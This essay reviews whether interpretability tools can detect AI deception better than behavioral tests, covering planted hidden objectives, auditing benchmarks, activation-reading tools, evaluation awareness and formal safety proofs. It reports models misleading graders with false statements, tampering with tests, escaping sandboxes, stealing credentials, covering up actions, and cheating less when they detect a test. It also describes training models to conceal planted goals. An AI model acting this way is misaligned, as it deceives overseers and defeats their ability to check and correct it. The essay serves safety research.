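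One difficulty is telling strategic deception from reflex. A dog that whines at the door when it just wants to play may only have learned that whining opens doors, while a poker player who bluffs is acting on a guess about what the opponent will think. Researchers have trained a model to answer wrongly whenever the user's name is Alice, and it is probably more like the dog. To find out, they would need more behavioral tests in which they change the circumstances and see whether the model adjusts.

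Roleplay is another problem. One prompt in MASK, a benchmark of model honesty, casts the model as a secret service agent who must answer the President's questions about a security breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro told the President that all was well but added stage directions about its posture and steady voice, as if writing fiction. MASK would count this as dishonest. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini what job the author of such a prompt probably had, it very often answered AI safety researcher. If a model treats an example as a story or a test, a detector may be right not to flag it.

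A prompt can also change what a model believes. The researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company. They did not count "I am Qwen" as a lie, because Gemini kept to this identity under questioning and was very hard to talk out of it. By contrast, it dropped the MASK characters almost every time someone told it to stop roleplaying. Researchers who assume that a model believes the same thing with and without the prompt will label some honest answers as lies.

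Sometimes a model writes in its chain of thought that it intends to deceive, so researchers can label the response deceptive. But if they label only these responses deceptive, they mislabel every unstated deception as "honest", and a detector can score well by recognizing the written statements of intent.

Smith and colleagues say that a model has a belief to the extent that treating it as having that belief predicts what it does. On this view, a label for deception summarizes the model's behavior, including what it would do in other situations, and no label could be independent of that behavior. Some philosophers instead hold that a belief must be an internal structure that represents what is believed. If they are right, researchers could in principle confirm deception by looking inside the model, but they would first need a tool they trusted to find the structure.

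### Planting the answer

If researchers cannot find examples they are sure of, they can plant a behavior in a model and see whether a tool finds it, as Hubinger recommends. They plant the behavior by training the model on examples of it, on invented documents that describe it, or on pairs of answers in which the preferred one shows it.

Researchers still rely on behavior, because they confirm that the planting worked by watching what the model does. This is enough for a harmless habit, but deception is harder to confirm. Training shapes what a model does, so a planted lie may be only a reflex. And if researchers train a model to hold a false belief and conceal it perfectly, its behavior can't show that the belief is there.

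Planted behaviors may also be easier to find than natural ones. To test this, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, planted three harmless quirks in two small open models: false facts about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military conversations. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that, for each quirk, the models showed it about equally often. Differences in how easily a tool found the same quirk should therefore come mostly from the training method. Earlier collections such as AuditBench also varied the training method but did not match how often the models showed each quirk.

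One of the tools, an activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer plain-English questions about another model's activations. It identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average. The researchers also trained new models to imitate the outputs of the models with planted quirks. The new models showed the quirk just as strongly, but the oracle identified it only 16.3% of the time, and only 5.6% when the imitated model had learned the quirk from pairs of answers. No training method was consistently the hardest across quirks, tools and base models, but the most realistic one, which worked the quirk into one stage of the developer's original training, usually gave one of the lowest scores. One possible explanation is that the usual planting data is written in an odd style, which leaves a mark that tools can detect.

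This affects how much evidence a clean audit provides. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of hiding a harmful behavior, and the tool never raises a false alarm. If the tool would catch the behavior 41.1% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to about 6%. If the tool would catch it 5.6% of the time, the chance falls only to about 9.5%. An auditor can't tell which figure to use without knowing which kind of planted model the real one resembles.

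In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) studied how planting a behavior affects the rest of the model. Two models from the earlier study gave false cake facts equally often, in about 71% of tests, but one was so damaged that it repeated itself in ordinary conversation. A tool that translates activations into words produced words related to the planted behavior more often for the less damaged model. The eleven earlier works they reviewed all reported how often the planted behavior appeared, but none directly measured how well the model could still hold a conversation.

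They then planted three biases in a medical setting, such as a tendency to recommend low doses for Asian patients, and had an AI agent audit 163 of the resulting models. Models that had kept more of their original abilities were not always easier to read. With the race bias, models that had kept more medical accuracy revealed more to one of the tools (a correlation of 0.49), but with the gender bias, models that had kept more conversational ability revealed less (−0.40). So researchers cannot simply adjust audit scores to allow for the damage. Wang and colleagues say that these correlations do not show that the damage caused the differences.

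They recommend training on pairs of answers and then blending the weights of the model with the planted bias with those of the original. Blending restored ordinary abilities, and moderate blending left the bias about as frequent. They call a planted model "realistic" if it is similar to the original in abilities, style and activations. This standard is sensible for a narrow bias, but a model that became misaligned during a long training run might differ from its starting point in many ways.

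### Can a tool be calibrated like a thermometer?

Defenders of interpretability can reply that these objections would rule out every measuring instrument. People calibrate a thermometer in melting ice and boiling water, where they already know the temperature, and then use it where they do not. Researchers can likewise calibrate a detector on cases where behavior is a good guide, such as a weak model telling obvious lies, and then use it on a capable model that behaves well only because it recognizes the test. The behavioral evidence only has to be right about the easy cases, so the labels from those cases stay correct even if behavioral testing fails on superhuman models.

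The reply also answers some of the other objections. People used thermometers long before they understood heat, so a detector doesn't need a complete and unique explanation of the network. Smith and colleagues think even an imperfect detector with any real signal could reduce risk, for example by showing investigators where to look. If the reply is right, interpretability depends on mainstream methods for its training examples but could still work if those methods fail on the models that matter most.

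A thermometer calibrated in a kettle works in a patient's mouth because mercury expands for the same reason in both. But mercury freezes at about −39 °C, so a thermometer that passed every test between 0 and 100 °C would still fail in colder weather, and those tests would not reveal the problem. Similarly, a deception detector calibrated on simple lies will transfer to the sophisticated deception people fear only if the same internal process is at work in both. Smith and colleagues call this an open empirical question and add that detectors based on behavior need some such consistency too. By default, they expect simple kinds of deception to use separate, specialized mechanisms. They also point out that a chess program can often play a discovered attack, in which one piece moves out of the way of another's attack, without having any component for discovered attacks, because it finds each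 one through its search for good moves. If deception comes out of general planning in the same way, there may be nothing for a probe to detect.

The detector also has to respond to that process, not to something that accompanied it during calibration, such as an odd style in the planting data. The link between the detector and the process must also survive further training, because a model trained against a detector may learn to deceive more effectively, as Dung and Mai fear for representation engineering. Researchers should therefore keep at least one detector out of training.

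The evidence so far suggests that transfer is weak. Szablewski and colleagues found that the same quirk at the same strength gave very different readings depending on how it was planted. Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools that had helped auditors with planted behaviors and found that they did not help predict behaviors that arose on their own. One of the three was natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in ordinary sentences. Neither result shows that transfer is impossible, since the models with planted quirks were very small, and predicting the effect of a prompt edit is a different task from finding a hidden goal.

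Researchers would get better evidence by fixing a tool's settings and then testing it on cases increasingly unlike those used for calibration, such as new training methods, larger models and unfamiliar behaviors. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing across many training methods for this reason. If accuracy holds at each step, it is reasonable to trust the tool one step further, and if it falls, the rate of decline gives some idea of where the tool will stop being useful. Agreement between tools that work on different principles would also help, as it does for mercury and gas thermometers, but it would be weaker evidence if researchers had tuned all the tools on the same planted models.

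Tools also need testing on faults that nobody planted. For example, an agent may report that it fixed a program when it had altered the tests, and researchers can check the saved files to see what it did. They are still labeling the fault from behavior, but the label is harder to fake because it comes from a record of actions rather than the model's account of itself. A tool that flagged such cases before anyone opened the files would show some transfer from planted faults to natural ones.

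No record of this kind will exist for a model capable enough to leave no trace. To trust a tool on such a model, researchers would need a reason to think the model cannot deceive without using the process the tool detects. They have a partial argument for this with the chain of thought, because today's models struggle to carry out complicated plans without writing out their reasoning. For activations, the nearest equivalent is Hubinger's suggestion that a model may not be able to get better at not thinking about an act while performing it. That would have to hold for models much more capable than any researchers have been able to test.

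## Has interpretability caught failures that behavioral testing missed?

Calibration gives researchers some reason to trust a tool on cases they cannot check, but a record of failures the tool has caught would give them a better one. Reports of such catches tend not to separate three questions: whether the tool revealed something that the model's behavior had not shown, whether it added anything to what a careful reader would learn from the transcript (the full record of what the model wrote and did), and whether someone confirmed the finding by other means. If a tool indicates that a model lied about a failed task, but the transcript already contains both the failure and the false report, the tool has at most explained a fault that a reader could have found without it.

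### Four teams and a planted objective

The best-known test is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained a model to do whatever it believed a reward model would score highly, including where reward models make mistakes. They then asked four teams to find this hidden aim without telling them how the model was trained.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reuses this model and describes how its hidden behavior was planted. The model, a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5, was trained on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed 52 preferences all reward models supposedly share. These ranged from the harmless (adding chocolate to recipes) to the harmful (not advising people to see a doctor). Further training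 taught the model to act on 47 of them and to conceal that it was doing so.

Three of the teams had the model's training data and its weights, which let them read its activations, and all three found the objective. The fourth team had only an API, the interface customers use to send prompts and get answers, and did not find the objective.

The result does not show how much the sparse autoencoders contributed, because the three successful teams also attacked the model's behavior and searched its training data. The invented documents were in that data, so a team could find the answer by searching for it. Only one team lacked access to the model's weights, and it may have been unlucky.

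In a follow-up by Bricken and colleagues, described by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, AI agents audited the same model. They succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training data left out the invented documents. The successful autoencoder may therefore have been a complicated way of searching the data. Everyone could confirm the answer because the researchers had planted it, but it remained unclear whether the activations had added anything.

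### What happened with 56 models

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise on a larger scale in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering the user, opposing AI regulation and being secretly loyal to a country, in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They planted each behavior in two ways, through example conversations or invented documents, and used two methods to train the models not to admit it, which produced 56 models. Models that had learned from documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts without the training against confession, and on about 2% after the more effective of the two methods.

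An AI agent then audited each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. At the end of a run, it could name up to ten suspected behaviors, and it succeeded if a language model judged that any of them matched the planted one. Under this generous rule, an agent that could only chat with the model succeeded about 37% of the time.

The two best tools were black-box, and each raised the average above 50%. They use a helper model to write many varied prompts, run them all, and return the answers together. One planted model, for example, praised everything that Anthropic researchers showed it and treated everyone else normally. When the agent had the model write messages in the voice of a user, some were written as if by Anthropic researchers. The agent sent these back as prompts and saw the flattery.

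The best white-box tool was the activation oracle. In one of the four training setups, agents with an oracle did better than agents without tools on 8 of the 14 behaviors. On opposition to AI regulation, they succeeded in 14 of 16 runs (88%), compared with 0% for agents that could only chat. This result covers one behavior in one training setup, which is one model out of 56.

A sparse autoencoder helped the agent find the same behavior in a model trained differently. It listed the features that were most active while the model answered 50 ordinary prompts, including features for AI governance and regulatory frameworks. The agent guessed that the model had unusual opinions about regulation and confirmed this by asking it. The agent's conversations had not given it this lead, but anyone who thought to ask about AI policy could have found the model's opposition, so the tool's benefit was a shorter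 search.

To check that the faults in AuditBench had been planted successfully, Sheshadri and colleagues prompted each model in ways designed to bring out its fault. Every fault in the benchmark can therefore be found by some behavioral test, and the benchmark measures how quickly an auditor finds it. A fault that no behavioral test could bring out would be the strongest case for interpretability, but AuditBench could not have included one.

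The averages may also understate what the tools can do. When the researchers examined each tool's output without an agent, they often found clear evidence that agents with the same tool had failed to use. Agents called a useful tool only five to ten times before going back to chatting. Some chased false leads, and some saw the true behavior without recognizing it as their target. A better auditor might get more out of an oracle, though it might get more out of the black-box tools too. The black-box tools may also have had an unfair advantage, since they worked especially well on models whose faults were planted by training on documents, and a real fault might be harder to bring out.

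### Turning activations into sentences

Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, are the most ambitious of these tools. Each consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives the activations at a single point in a text and writes a short description of them. The reconstructor then produces an estimate of the original activations from the description alone. Training reduces the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², the squared distance between the original activations h and the reconstruction ĥ. The reconstructor learns directly from its errors, while the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller distance. The idea is that a description good enough to rebuild the activations must contain much of what was in them. The finished autoencoders reached an explained variance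 of 0.6–0.8.

This training does not require descriptions to be true or even readable. The researchers first trained both models on summaries of ordinary text, because without that step some runs produced gibberish descriptions that still gave good reconstructions. To check whether the two models were using a private code, they also reworded the descriptions, shuffled their parts or translated them into French. Each change made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so the ordinary meaning of the words seems to carry most of the information.

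The descriptions still contain many false details. One description of a passage on Korean history cited a royal chronicle that the passage did not mention. Broad themes were right more often than details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several neighboring points in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore looked for repeated themes. They could establish these patterns only for claims about the text, which can be checked, and had to assume that the same patterns hold for claims about what the model was thinking.

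AI auditors then examined the hidden-objective model without access to its training data. Those with a natural language autoencoder could find the root cause, which earlier tools had not reliably made possible. Those with a sparse autoencoder did no better than those without one. In a typical success, the auditor asked for a recipe, noticed unwanted chocolate, and found autoencoder descriptions that identified the chocolate as a known bias of reward models. Someone reading only the transcript would have noticed the chocolate but had no reason to connect it with reward models. The auditor's finding matched the planted objective, and this is the best evidence so far that reading activations can reveal something a transcript doesn't.

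The autoencoder may have partly recalled the Oxford study instead of reading it from the activations, because it began as a copy of the audited model and its weights contained what that model had learned from the invented documents. Autoencoders trained on a later layer did not mention reward models, and an auditor of an ordinary model would not know which layer to choose. When auditors could search the early training data, they often found the documents almost immediately, and the autoencoder was nearly a distraction. The grading rules also counted an audit as successful if the evidence came from the model's internals alone. That is reasonable when the researchers know the answer, but an auditor of a real model would be left with an unconfirmed interpretation.

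### Faults that nobody planted

In the best-confirmed case in a real model, the failure was already visible in its behavior. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Descriptions of the model's activations showed that it had settled on the user's supposed native language long before it replied, sometimes before the prompt contained any plausible clue. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect that the training data contained prompts translated into English but paired with answers in the original language, and they found such examples. Interpretability helped find the cause of a known failure, and the training data confirmed that cause independently of the model's behavior and activations.

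In another case, automated behavioral audits had found that Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored surprising results from its tools. In one test, researchers rigged a tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. According to the descriptions, it had worked out the answer before it used the tool. Words about deception appeared only when it gave the answer, and the researchers concluded that it had noticed the mismatch but had not planned to hide it. An attribution graph, which estimates which internal features caused an output, confirmed that the model had calculated the answer in advance. The graph did not settle what the model intended, which is what matters for safety.

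An example closer to what people fear comes from Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) presented in April as the company's most capable model. During training, the model had to complete a task without using macros, which are stored sequences of commands. It used one anyway and wrote "No_macro_used=True" at the top of the script. Natural language autoencoders produced descriptions of reasoning that the model had not written down. These descriptions referred to a presumed grader and to the false statement as a way to mislead it.

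The concealment was visible in the script, which contained both the forbidden macro and a statement that there was none. The autoencoder added a motive, which matters because a model might write such a statement out of carelessness. But a careful reader of the script would probably suspect an attempt to fool a checker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give no independent confirmation of the motive in this case.

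The researchers did test the general idea on Opus 4.6 in a simpler setting. The user asked for an odd number, but the instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then edited the descriptions of the model's activations to say that even numbers brought a penalty, converted the edited text back into activations, and nudged the model in that direction. It gave odd numbers more often than after a random nudge, so the descriptions captured something that affected its choice. This gives some support to the reading of the macro case, though the evidence comes from a different model and a much easier task.

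*Overview*, an outside summary of the system card, lists other misconduct by earlier versions of Mythos Preview, including sandbox escapes, credential theft and deliberate cover-ups, and reports that the final version did these things far less. Escapes and credential theft can leave traces in the logs, where people can find them without reading activations. Interpretability matters more for judging whether a cover-up was deliberate.

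### What a careful reader already knows

Karvonen and colleagues measured how much such interpretability tools add to what a transcript shows. Their system, CHIVE, first samples 30 responses to each of many prompts and picks out unexpected behavior. An AI investigator then runs 5–15 experiments on each behavior, editing the prompt and measuring how often the behavior still occurs. In one example, misleading parameter names caused a model to make a coding mistake, so renaming the parameters should prevent it.

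The researchers then showed the transcript and a proposed edit to a different AI model, usually Claude Opus 4.8, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behavior. Some of these predictors could also query the first model's activations up to five times, with an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. None of the predictors with these tools did better than one that had only the transcript. This held for two studied models and three families of predictor, even when the researchers tried to get the predictors to use the tools better.

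The tools sometimes helped. In the coding example, a description showed that the model thought it was choosing a number between a minimum and a maximum, which pointed to the misleading names. But in other cases the output left out what mattered or misled the predictor. It usually included the feature of the prompt and the behavior, both of which the predictor could already see in the transcript, but almost never indicated whether the feature had caused the behavior.

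Karvonen and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, discuss what this means for the company, which often uses these tools in its safety reports. They point out that most behaviors in their test were simple, such as coding errors and odd choices in stories. A model that writes code to fool a grader may have clearer internal representations of what it is doing. Anyone who can run the edited prompt doesn't need a tool to predict the result, but safety reports use interpretability where that check isn't available. Investigators may also focus on unusually specific or surprising readings, which could be more useful than the average reading in the test.

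The researchers think doubts about the tools remain despite these differences. Safety reports often make claims about what a model believed, for example that it considered a way round its permissions legitimate. Such a claim is reassuring only if the model would have held back had it thought otherwise, and the tools failed to improve predictions of this kind. The researchers also note that most case studies in safety reports don't compare the tool's findings with those of a reader given only the transcript, so nobody can tell how much the tool contributed. They still consider the tools valuable, but recommend treating claims about causes as "suggestive evidence" until tools do better on tests like theirs.

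Such a comparison would be easy to run for the macro case. Anthropic could give the transcript to several readers without the autoencoder, ask them why the model wrote the false line, and count how many mention a grader. If most do, the autoencoder mainly showed what readers could already infer from the transcript, but if few do, the case would be much stronger evidence than it is now.

### Recognizing a test without mentioning it

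The strongest case that interpretability provides unique evidence comes from models that recognize a test but don't write this down. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer who is about to replace it is having an affair. Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But according to the natural language autoencoder, the model thought the scenario felt constructed to manipulate it.

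Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such signs in 16 kinds of test. They took 50 random points from each transcript and counted the transcript as test-aware if the description of any point referred to a test. By this measure, more than 5% of transcripts were test-aware in 10 of the 16, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. For comparison, they applied the method to 50 of Anthropic's internal sessions with Claude Code, its programming assistant. It flagged two, both conversations about designing tests. With a sample of only 50, the true rate in such sessions could be as high as about 14%, so a test that scores just over 5% is not clearly different from ordinary work.

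Nobody can observe what a model believes, so the researchers checked whether their measure changed when the belief probably did. They rewrote test prompts to look more realistic, such as by turning a multiple-choice chemistry question into a casual message from someone in a laboratory. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same in all eleven rewritten tests, though some of the drops were small enough to be chance. They also pushed the activations towards or away from the idea of being tested, and the measure changed accordingly. That is weaker evidence, because a tool that reads activations should detect a change made directly to them.

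Some descriptions only identified the format of SWE-bench, a well-known set of programming problems, and a model may recognize a benchmark without behaving differently. On the blackmail test, the method found less awareness than the model had openly expressed, partly because it sampled only 50 points from a response with thousands of points. The researchers recommend using the measure to compare tests, not to estimate the probability that a model thinks it is being tested.

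Anthropic now publishes a related score. An AI investigator with interpretability tools reviews each automated audit transcript, and a judge model scores it from 1 to 10. A transcript counts as showing evaluation awareness only if it scores 6 or more, which means that readings of the model's internals connect its awareness of a test to a particular choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts showed evaluation awareness, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

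One of cheema's criticisms is that confusing wording and incomplete results leave it unclear how common the awareness is. Part of the problem is that scores from 2 to 5 cover both weak evidence and awareness that did not affect any choice, so the 43% leaves out transcripts in which the model recognized a test and behaved as usual. The investigator also sees both the transcript and the activations, so it is unclear from the score which of them the evidence came from. Finally, saying that a state of mind affected a choice is a causal claim, and Karvonen and colleagues found that the tools did not help with such claims.

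The other criticism is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changes the model's behavior, or in which direction. Suppose an audit finds misconduct in 2% of transcripts, an invented figure. If awareness suppressed misconduct in all of the 43%, the rate without it would be 45%. If awareness caused all the misconduct the audit found, the rate without it would be zero. The score does almost nothing to narrow this range.

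Behavioral experiments have begun to measure how differently models act in tests and in real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) gives the figures behind OpenAI's finding that its models respect warnings less often in tests. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared six models' test results with similar real programming sessions and found gaps of 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models wrote that they were being evaluated in 57.0–83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6–23.5% of real ones. They respected the warning in 61.3% of attempts when they guessed the test's purpose correctly, but in 22.8% when they took it for a test of resistance to malicious instructions. Hsu and Arnesen caution that the match between test cases and real ones is approximate.

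An outside experiment on Fable 5.2 found a large effect in the opposite direction. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task that tempted it to cheat, then added one line saying the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. Cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while the same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1 (57% to 53%). The experiment took a few days and covered one task, and peralice calls it very tentative, but it measures what the 43% does not. It also required careful reading, because Fable 5.2 seemed so honest that peralice at first suspected the grader of false alarms, until a closer look showed that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code.

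Researchers can also tell from a model's behavior, without reading its activations, that it has recognized a test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognized a benchmark of difficult web searches while working on it and decrypted the answers.

The published numbers also suggest that awareness does not fully explain the better test results. Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 have almost the same awareness score, but Help Net Security reports that Opus 5.5 went outside the weakened sandbox in 3.3% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1. The scores come from different tests, so this is only weak evidence that Anthropic had fixed at least part of the fault.

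### Why Anthropic's interpretability team changed course

In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term goal of fully understanding how neural networks work. The team now focuses on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, particularly detecting misaligned thinking that models do not write down and tracing the causes of unwanted behavior. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar shift a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

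Reading what models write may be getting less useful. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators of these incidents want to know what the model was thinking when it acted, which Lindsey considers a natural question for interpretability.

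These reasons concern what safety work needs, and the need could be urgent even if the tools can't meet it. CHIVE is a reason for caution, because it found that the tools were weak at explaining causes, which the team now wants to do. But a transcript-only reader did as well as the tools partly because the transcripts contained so much, and it would have less to go on if models wrote down less of their reasoning. The tools could then become more useful without improving. They would also become harder to check, because researchers now rely on transcripts for much of the checking.

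### What the record supports

There is good evidence that reading activations can point an auditor towards a fault sooner than conversation alone, at least for some planted behaviors, and that the readings contain information the model has not written down. But none of the published cases here shows a dangerous behavior in a real model that behavioral testing had missed, that a careful reader would not have suspected, and that someone then confirmed independently. Researchers have confirmed the language fault most firmly, but anyone could see it. Unspoken awareness of tests is the best candidate for something behavior does not show, but researchers cannot confirm it directly.

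Much of the confirmation of interpretability findings still came from behavior, as in AuditBench and the odd-number experiment, so it would weaken if behavioral testing became unreliable. Combining interpretability with behavioral testing would not guarantee safety either, since researchers in a 2026 study misled both black-box and white-box audits.

Developers can sometimes confirm a suspected cause by searching the training data, as Anthropic did with the mistranslated examples. The result does not depend on how the model behaves when it is watched. But this works only for faults that leave a trace in the data, and a motive that emerged from long reinforcement learning might leave none that a search could find. It also requires access, so the outside assessors now entering AI companies would need the training data as well as the weights to use it.

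## What does a proof of safety take for granted?

Interpretability researchers still confirm much of what they find by watching how the model behaves. Anyone can check a mathematical proof line by line without trusting its author or the system it describes, but the proof's assumptions have to come from outside it.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) grouped several proposals of this kind under the name "guaranteed safe AI". Its 17 authors include Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The systems in the paper have three parts. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification states, also mathematically, which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks the AI, or a plan or program it has produced, against the other two, and gives either a proof that the specification holds or a bound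 on the probability that it fails.

The AI's output reaches the outside world only if it passes this check, so in principle the safeguard would work even if the AI's alignment had failed completely.

The verifier is the easiest part to trust. Finding a proof may take enormous effort, but a program of a few hundred lines can check it, and people can inspect a program that short. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0 to level 10 and think only the top three levels give strong guarantees. Ordinary tests rank near the bottom. Even an automated search that would eventually try every possible input ranks below the top three, unless someone can calculate how much it has covered so far.

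### A sound proof and a harmed patient

In an example with invented numbers, a pump feeds a drug into a patient's blood at 10 mg per hour. The drug becomes dangerous at 6 mg/L, so the specification is that its concentration stays below that. In the world model, patients remove the drug at a rate equal to its concentration multiplied by their clearance, which is the volume of blood cleared of the drug each hour. The model also contains two assumptions: every patient's clearance is between 2 and 6 L/h, and no patient has any of the drug in their blood at the start.

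The proof is that at 5 mg/L, even the patient in the model who clears the drug most slowly removes 2 × 5 = 10 mg per hour, as much as the pump delivers, so the concentration can't rise further. It therefore never exceeds 5 mg/L in any patient the model covers, which keeps it below 6 mg/L.

A nurse connects the pump to a patient with failing kidneys, who clears only 1 L/h. At 6 mg/L this patient removes 6 mg per hour while the pump delivers 10, so the concentration keeps rising toward 10 mg/L. The drug harms the patient even though the proof contains no mistake. Checking the proof again would not help, because the error is in the assumption that every patient clears at least 2 L/h.

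The specification can also be inadequate. A pump that never switched on would satisfy it, because it doesn't require the pump to treat the patient. The limit of 6 mg/L may also be too high for someone who takes another medicine.

### Where the world model comes from

Experts can write a world model by hand, as engineers already do for aircraft controllers and some self-driving cars, and scientists do for epidemics. The evidence for such a model comes from measurements, such as drug clearance in hundreds of patients. It doesn't rely on any AI training method, so the proof stays independent of mainstream methods. But Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that people can write accurate enough models by hand for an AI that deals directly with human users, the world economy or a sensitive ecosystem. The most ambitious version would derive the model from the laws of physics. That would take immense computation,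 and physics alone can't determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells that someone has to measure.

A neural network could learn the world model from data instead. Learned models are often confidently wrong in unfamiliar situations, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a Bayesian approach, which keeps many candidate models and weights them by how well they explain the data. Where the candidates' predictions differ, the verifier can treat the outcome as uncertain. The exact weights usually take too much computation, so a neural network would estimate them, as in Bengio's plans for Scientist AI. The estimates should approach the correct weights with more training, but training has to stop at some point, and someone must then find out how accurate the estimates are.

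The obvious way to check the network's predictions is behavioral testing, which means running it on cases it has not seen. A network that only predicts drug levels has no apparent reason to fool its testers, so these tests are more trustworthy than tests of an agent. They can still miss whatever is absent from the data. If a hospital's records include nobody with failing kidneys, more tests on the same records will not show how the network performs on such patients.

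A language model could also write the world model as a computer program. This would take much less human work, and people could read the program, unlike a neural network. If experts audit every line, they can vouch for the program much as if they had written it. If it is too long for that, its accuracy depends on the competence and honesty of the language model, which developers establish through feedback training and behavioral testing. Omissions are the hardest errors to catch, because an auditor who reads that clearance lies between 2 and 6 L/h will notice nothing wrong without already knowing about the exceptions. Dalrymple and colleagues propose checking whether an AI-generated collection of models gives enough weight to models built by scientists. This would expose an AI that ignored established science, but not one that made errors where scientists have no model yet.

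Computers are the easiest systems to model, since their designers wrote down how they should behave. People are much harder. Dalrymple and colleagues note that an accurate model of human behavior would itself be a human-level AI, so they suggest allowing for a range of possible human actions and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. For a delivery robot, the model could let a pedestrian move in any direction at up to 13 metres per second, faster than any sprinter on record, so nobody would have to predict what the pedestrian will do. Institutions also have written rules, but a model built from a bank's rules describes how its employees ought to act, and the dangerous cases are often those in which someone breaks the rules or an AI talks them into it.

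Dalrymple and colleagues argue that if AI becomes dangerous enough to need safety proofs, models accurate enough for those proofs must be possible. The most worrying scenarios involve an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans, which it could do only if it predicted the world accurately. But the accurate model may exist only inside the AI that people don't trust, in a form they can't read. To get it out, they would need interpretability or would have to trust the AI's own description of it. An AI can also do harm with a narrower model than a proof requires. To deceive one official, it might need to understand only that official, while the proof has to cover everyone the AI might approach.

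Defenders of world models have a better reply to people who reject such models altogether. Every safety method relies on beliefs about the world that may be false, and a world model at least puts those beliefs in writing, where others can dispute them.

### Where the specification comes from

For narrow tasks, engineers can write the specification by hand, without relying on an AI method to confirm that it is right. They can sometimes make a hard task easier by specifying the whole system rather than its parts. For example, nobody can define mathematically what it means to recognize a pedestrian correctly, but engineers can define what it means for a car not to hit one.

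Harm in general is much harder to define. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never offer harmful advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on many facts about the world, so the specification would need a very detailed world model. They consider requiring only that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful. The verifier would then need a reliable way to read the chatbot's beliefs instead of those facts. That method would have to come from interpretability, and researchers have not yet found a reliable way to label even deceptive statements.

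A neural network could instead learn from human judgements what people count as harmful. The reward model in RLHF learns in a very similar way, so a proof built on a learned specification inherits RLHF's weaknesses. Dalrymple and colleagues explain that several different reward functions usually fit the same human choices, and even unlimited data would not show which is right. Researchers also usually can't interpret the learned network.

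A proof based on a network trained on people's judgements would show that the AI satisfies the network, not the people. This difference matters most when the AI is a capable planner. Suppose the network wrongly accepts one dangerous plan in a million. A planner that considers a billion dangerous plans would find about a thousand that the network accepts, and the verifier would approve them all.

AI systems could help people write better specifications by hand. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that an AI could look for cases where two proposed specifications give different answers. A person can judge such a case even if the AI that found it is unreliable, so this use requires little trust, although the AI still chooses which cases people see. Having an AI translate an ordinary sentence into a formal statement requires more trust, because the translation can be well formed and still have a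 different meaning from the sentence.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most approaches to AI safety need some kind of formal specification, so the problem is not specific to theirs. They are right, but this means verification and mainstream methods can fail together. If nobody can say precisely what people want, the reward model and the specification will both be wrong.

### Proving something about the network itself

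Researchers don't need a separate world model if they only want to prove something about a network's answers. They can prove that a network answers correctly at least 95% of the time by trying every input. A computer can easily do this for a network that finds the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, which has 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible inputs, but a language model has far too many.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), by Gross and colleagues, describes a way to shorten such proofs by using an explanation of how the network works. They studied transformers, the kind of network behind language models, but used small ones with a single layer that find the largest of several numbers. Suppose the explanation is that the network gives larger numbers more weight. A proof could then compare the weights for each pair of numbers, roughly 4,000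 cases instead of 17 million, and set limits on the effect of everything the explanation leaves out. The result is a lower bound on the network's accuracy.

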